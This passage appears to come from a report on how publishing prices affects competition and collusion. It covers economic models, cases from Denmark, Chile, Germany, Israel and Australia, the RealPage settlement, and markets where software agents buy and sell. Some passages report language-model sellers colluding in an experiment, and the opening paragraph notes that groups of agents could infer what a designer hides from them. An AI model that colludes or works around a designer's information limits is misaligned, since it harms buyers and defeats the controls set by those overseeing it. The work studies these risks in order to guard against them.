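The hidden-profile results are somewhat reassuring here because most of the models were bad at pooling facts even when they had good reason to. But this protection is likely to weaken as models improve. If a group of agents can combine scattered facts well enough to choose the right candidate 85% of the time, it can probably also work out what a designer has tried to keep from it.

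## Publishing prices to buyers and sellers alike

In most real markets, anyone can read a published price, so a designer that publishes prices to help buyers find the cheapest offer also helps sellers watch one another. Sellers that see each other's prices can punish a price cut sooner, but a price cut also wins more customers when more buyers notice it.

### When more buyers compare prices

In the price-setting version of the two-seller market, every buyer has so far known both prices. Suppose instead that only a share φ of buyers compare prices, and the others choose a seller at random. At the collusive margin of 6, each seller still earns 18. If one seller cuts its margin slightly below 6, it wins all the buyers who compare, which adds 18φ to its profit.

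Once the other seller notices the cheating, the two compete. Whatever the other charges, each can earn 18(1 − φ) by keeping a margin of 6 and serving only its half of the buyers who don't compare prices, and this is also what each earns on average in the one-shot equilibrium. A cheating seller therefore earns 18φ more per period than it would by colluding until the other notices, and 18φ less per period afterwards, so φ cancels out. If the other seller notices after k periods, collusion holds when δᵏ ≥ 1/2, the same condition as when every buyer compared prices.

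Suppose a quarter of buyers compare prices at first, and a seller takes four periods to notice a price cut. Publishing prices then raises the share to three quarters and shortens the delay to one period. The table assumes the sellers collude whenever they can.

| Discount factor δ | Profit of each seller before publication | Profit after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| From 0.50 to 0.84 | 13.5 | 18 |
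| Above 0.84 | 18 | 18 |

Buyers gain a lot if the sellers are too impatient to collude, and lose if publication lets the sellers start colluding. With five sellers, the harmful range narrows to between 0.80 and 0.95, because a cheater takes customers from four rivals instead of one.

Informed buyers can do more when products differ. Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, models two petrol stations at opposite ends of a road, where some drivers know both prices. If the stations are equally good, Luco's formulas imply that doubling the share of informed drivers halves both the competitive price and the highest price the stations can sustain through threats of retaliation, provided a station that undercuts the collusive price can't win every informed driver.

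The published data must also be detailed and recent enough to expose a cheater. Sellers could learn little from a regional average about who had cut prices, but buyers also couldn't use it to find the cheapest offer.

### Concrete in Denmark and petrol in Chile

In October 1993, Denmark's Competition Council decided to publish what individual firms charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete. The firms had public list prices but gave customers confidential discounts, typically of more than a quarter. The Council hoped builders would bargain harder once they knew what others paid.

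The Danish competition authority collected invoices from 18 ready-mixed concrete plants in three regions and published each plant's prices about three months later. Between January and October 1994, the average price rose by 19%, while consumer prices rose by about 2%. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) conclude in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* that publishing the prices helped the firms avoid competing.

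The pattern was clearest around Aarhus, where plants with published prices sold nearly all the concrete. The Council published the first figures on 8 April, and by July the four plants there had raised their prices by 20–25%. Prices then stayed near that level. Their variation around the average fell from up to 30% early on to only 2–4% by the end of the period, and the largest discounts disappeared. Prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the Council covered only half of the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were so far apart that each may have had a local monopoly.

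Demand for concrete was recovering at the time, but the plants had plenty of spare capacity and the price of cement was falling. A more serious problem is that Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before January 1994 and none from regions without publication. Construction had just been through a recession, so the January prices may have been unusually low, and the discounts might have ended even without publication. The differences between regions make this less likely but don't rule it out. The Council stopped publishing in December 1996, acknowledging that list and actual prices had moved closer only because actual prices had risen.

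The three-month delay probably hurt buyers more than sellers. Old figures are of limited use to a builder who needs a quote today, but patient sellers can still use them to see who has been giving discounts.

Chile's petrol stations provide a better test because the government introduced publication in stages. Between March and July 2012, one group of regions after another joined a website where stations had to post any price change within 15 minutes. Luco compared stations in six cities and found that publication raised margins by 9% on average. The increase was similar across the four main brands, and it stayed between 8% and 11% whichever city Luco left out.

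After July, every region had the website, so there were none without it to compare with. However, an estimate that used only data through August 2012 gave almost the same increase. Luco had no direct evidence that stations coordinated, but ruled out several other explanations, including a merger and changes in how stations advertised their services.

The effect varied by location, with margins rising by about 12% in the poorest areas and falling by about 4% in the richest. Luco also found that margins were lower in the areas where people searched most for petrol prices on a smartphone app. This fits the model, but it is only a correlation, and the data don't show whether a search came from a driver looking for cheap petrol or a station manager checking on a rival.

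Sellers had a stronger reason than drivers to check the published prices. A driver who filled a 50-litre tank every week could save only $8 to $38 a year by using the cheapest station nearby instead of choosing at random. By Luco's rough calculation, the average station gained about $27,000 in 2013.

### Petrol in Germany and supermarkets in Israel

Germany introduced a similar system for petrol in September 2013. *Whom to Inform about Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2023) compared German stations with stations in France, which had published its prices since 2007. The reform lowered petrol prices by about 2.7% and diesel prices by about 1.8%. These reductions of roughly 3 and 2 cents per litre are large compared with stations' typical gross margins of about 11 cents, because taxes and crude oil make up most of the pump price.

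German sellers had much less to learn from publication because the big oil companies already required their stations to record local rivals' prices several times a day. Publication therefore mainly informed drivers, as if φ had risen while k stayed the same.

Comparing petrol and diesel provides a further test. The same stations sell both, so a change in how well stations could watch each other should have affected both similarly. Diesel drivers travel almost twice as far as petrol drivers, so they had more reason to know prices already. Before the reform, they reported about 64% more prices per vehicle to one price-comparison app. They should therefore have learned less from publication, and diesel prices did fall by less than petrol prices.

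The effect was strongest in January 2014, as a period of intense public interest ended, and then settled at 1–2%. Prices fell further where local radio stations began to broadcast the cheapest offers. The main weakness is that the German prices from before the reform were reported by app users and may not be representative. Montag and colleagues found a similar pattern in official weekly prices from other EU countries. Estimates for Germany still vary, and some earlier ones suggested that prices rose slightly at first.

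In Israel, a regulation required supermarkets to post the price of every item online. Ater and Rigbi (2019), in *Price Transparency, Media and Informative Advertising*, used several comparison groups and found that prices fell by 4–5%, mainly in the more expensive chains. They report that shoppers rarely visited the comparison websites. Shoppers instead learned how the chains compared from journalists, who analyzed the data, and from discount chains, which quoted the journalists' results in their advertisements. A shopper would be more likely to believe a newspaper's survey than a chain's own claim to be cheap.

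An earlier version, *The Effects of Mandatory Disclosure of Supermarket Prices* (2018), gave more weight to the websites and reported that prices fell as more people used them. Either way, the fall reflects both publication and heavy press coverage, so a regulator that published the same data without attracting attention might achieve much less.

### Why the results differ

In a summary of the German work, Montag argues that publishing prices is most likely to lower them when buyers know little beforehand, sellers already know a lot, and at least three sellers compete. Denmark fits this explanation well, because publication there revealed discounts that sellers had kept secret from one another. Montag also notes that app developers could get the data more easily in Germany than in Chile. Within a year, 44 websites and apps were passing German prices on to drivers.

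The four markets differ in too many ways to show how much each condition matters, so comparisons within one market are more convincing. In Chile, the same website raised margins in some neighbourhoods and lowered them in others. In Germany, the same reform had a larger effect on the fuel whose buyers knew less. Both results suggest that publishing data helps buyers only if it changes what they do. *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (2026), the final version of the German study, also finds that the effect is stronger when there are more sellers.

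### Making prices simpler to compare

Even when prices are public, buyers may struggle to keep up with them. By early 2026, German fuel stations were changing their prices more than 20 times a day. From 1 April, a new law let them raise prices only once a day, at noon, but cut them at any time. Drivers could then find the lowest prices by filling up in the late morning.

Yet Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* that average petrol margins rose by 5–6 cents per litre, with no clear change for diesel. One possible reason is that a station that cuts its price too far can't raise it again until the next noon, so starting high is safer. Rivals may also find it easier to coordinate on predictable prices.

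This evidence is still weak. The law applied to every station at once, so Jung and colleagues could only compare the two weeks after it took effect with the two weeks before, during a fuel crisis and over Easter. They found that the effect faded. The German government told the Bundestag that the gap between pump and wholesale prices jumped on 1 April, peaked again on 8 April, and then returned to roughly its late-March level.

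A designer could publish only the cheapest offers. Austria does this for petrol, showing drivers only the cheaper half of stations, so a station has to keep its price low to appear. Martin estimated a model of the German petrol market and found that consumers do best with an intermediate level of transparency. Duso (2026), writing for Germany's Monopolies Commission, proposed letting the government limit published fuel prices to the lowest ones.

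Rivals can still see cheating on this kind of list, because a seller that undercuts a collusive price goes straight to the top. The list helps because sellers compete to get on it, which works only if enough buyers use the list.

Withholding data from one seller can also backfire. After an Australian antitrust case about petrol, one chain lost access to detailed data on rivals' prices while the others kept theirs. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) found that competition weakened and margins rose. A seller that can't see its rivals' price cuts can't match them quickly, so it is in effect committed to its own price. Its rivals can then price slightly below it without starting a price war. Il Sole 24 Ore's *High petrol prices aren't just down to the war* puts the extra profit at A$33 million a year.

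Unequal data had the opposite effect on the language-model sellers in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, where it lowered prices. Those sellers colluded when both could see everything, so the designer had more to gain by disrupting them. Data that only one side has can evidently soften competition as well as weaken collusion.

### Restricting announcements and shared data

Some published prices are of little use to buyers because no one can buy at them. Container shipping companies used to announce price increases weeks ahead without committing to them. A company could announce an increase, see whether its rivals announced one too, and drop the plan if they didn't. According to Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, the European Commission required the companies to stop publishing such non-binding intentions in 2016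 but did not fine them.

Under the commitments that the Commission accepted, a price that a company announced became a maximum it had to honour. Customers could then rely on announced prices, and announcing a high price to test rivals' reactions became riskier. A platform for software agents could apply the same rule by publishing only offers that a buyer can accept immediately.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and it drew on detailed, nearly current information about rents and vacancies from competing landlords. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and eight state attorneys general sued the company, which they said "collects, combines, and exploits landlords' competitively sensitive information". Tenants never saw this information and couldn't use it to find a cheaper flat, so it had none of the benefits of a public price list.

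In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement that would bar RealPage's software from using competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent. RealPage could train its models on such data only once it is at least 12 months old. The models could still reflect general patterns in demand, but not what a rival is charging now. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned the rents of competing landlords.

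That last term matters because sharing data may not be the main problem. Joseph Harrington, whose definition of collusion Calvano and colleagues follow, argues that the harm comes from how a common supplier's software sets prices, not from the data it pools. In the two-seller quantity market, for example, if a supplier programs both sellers to maximize their joint profit, each produces 3 units even if neither learns anything about the other. If the supplier shows each seller everything about its rival but programs both to maximize only their own current profit, each produces 4.

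The supplier's own incentives also matter. Sugaya and Wolitzky note Harrington's 2022 point that a supplier selling to each firm separately may want its customers to earn more than firms without the software, rather than to maximize the customers' joint profit. Harrington's later work, including a paper with Juan Ortner, studies suppliers that do pursue the customers' profit. In the model with Ortner, where demand varies from firm to firm but not overall, such a supplier does best by telling its customers everything.

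Sharing data can harm buyers by making collusion more profitable, or by making it possible in the first place. In the earlier market where demand is either 10 − p or 6 − p, buyers' surplus averages 34 if the sellers compete, 10 if they collude without knowing demand, and 8.5 if they collude and know it. If patient sellers would collude anyway, the data accounts for only 1.5 of the 25.5 that buyers lose. But if the sellers couldn't have detected cheating without the data, it accounts for the whole loss. Harrington's argument is strongest when one program sets everyone's prices, and weakest when separate firms use the data to watch one another, as the Danish concrete makers probably did.

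### When the buyers are agents too

A software agent that shops for someone can read every price at once, which removes the main obstacle that Chilean drivers faced. If all buyers used such agents, φ would be close to 1, and two competing sellers of an identical product would earn almost no profit. But φ cancels out of the condition for collusion, so two patient sellers could still collude even if every buyer compared prices perfectly. The sellers' software can read the same prices, and may match a price cut before many buyers have acted on it.

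Buyers' agents could respond by combining their orders. Suppose they save up 14 periods' worth of purchases and place them all at once. A seller that undercuts then wins 14 periods' worth of sales before its rival can retaliate, and the next chance to sell is 14 periods away. At δ = 0.95, profits that far ahead are worth 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49, times as much as profits today. This is just below the one half needed to sustain full collusion. Saving up 13 periods' worth would not be enough. This theoretical prediction applies only to things that buyers can store or wait for.

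A platform could also stop publishing prices and let buyers' agents ask each seller for a private quote. People rarely have time to ask every seller, but software can do it easily. Buyers could then compare offers while each seller saw only its own, and sellers could again give secret discounts, as Danish concrete makers did before 1994.

Sellers could get around this by sending out agents that pose as buyers. Idowu and colleagues point out that developers can copy or modify AI agents at almost no cost, so banning one fake buyer would achieve little. The platform would have to verify who each buyer represents, or charge a deposit that it refunds only after a purchase.

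An agent that can read every price still adds nothing to φ if it accepts the first satisfactory offer. And if sellers can recognise the agents that do compare prices, they can offer low prices only to those agents and charge everyone else more. In Israel, the discount chains' advertisements put pressure on the prices that all shoppers paid, including those who never looked at the data. A platform that wants the same result would have to require sellers to offer every buyer the same price, which again makes it easy for rivals to learn that price.
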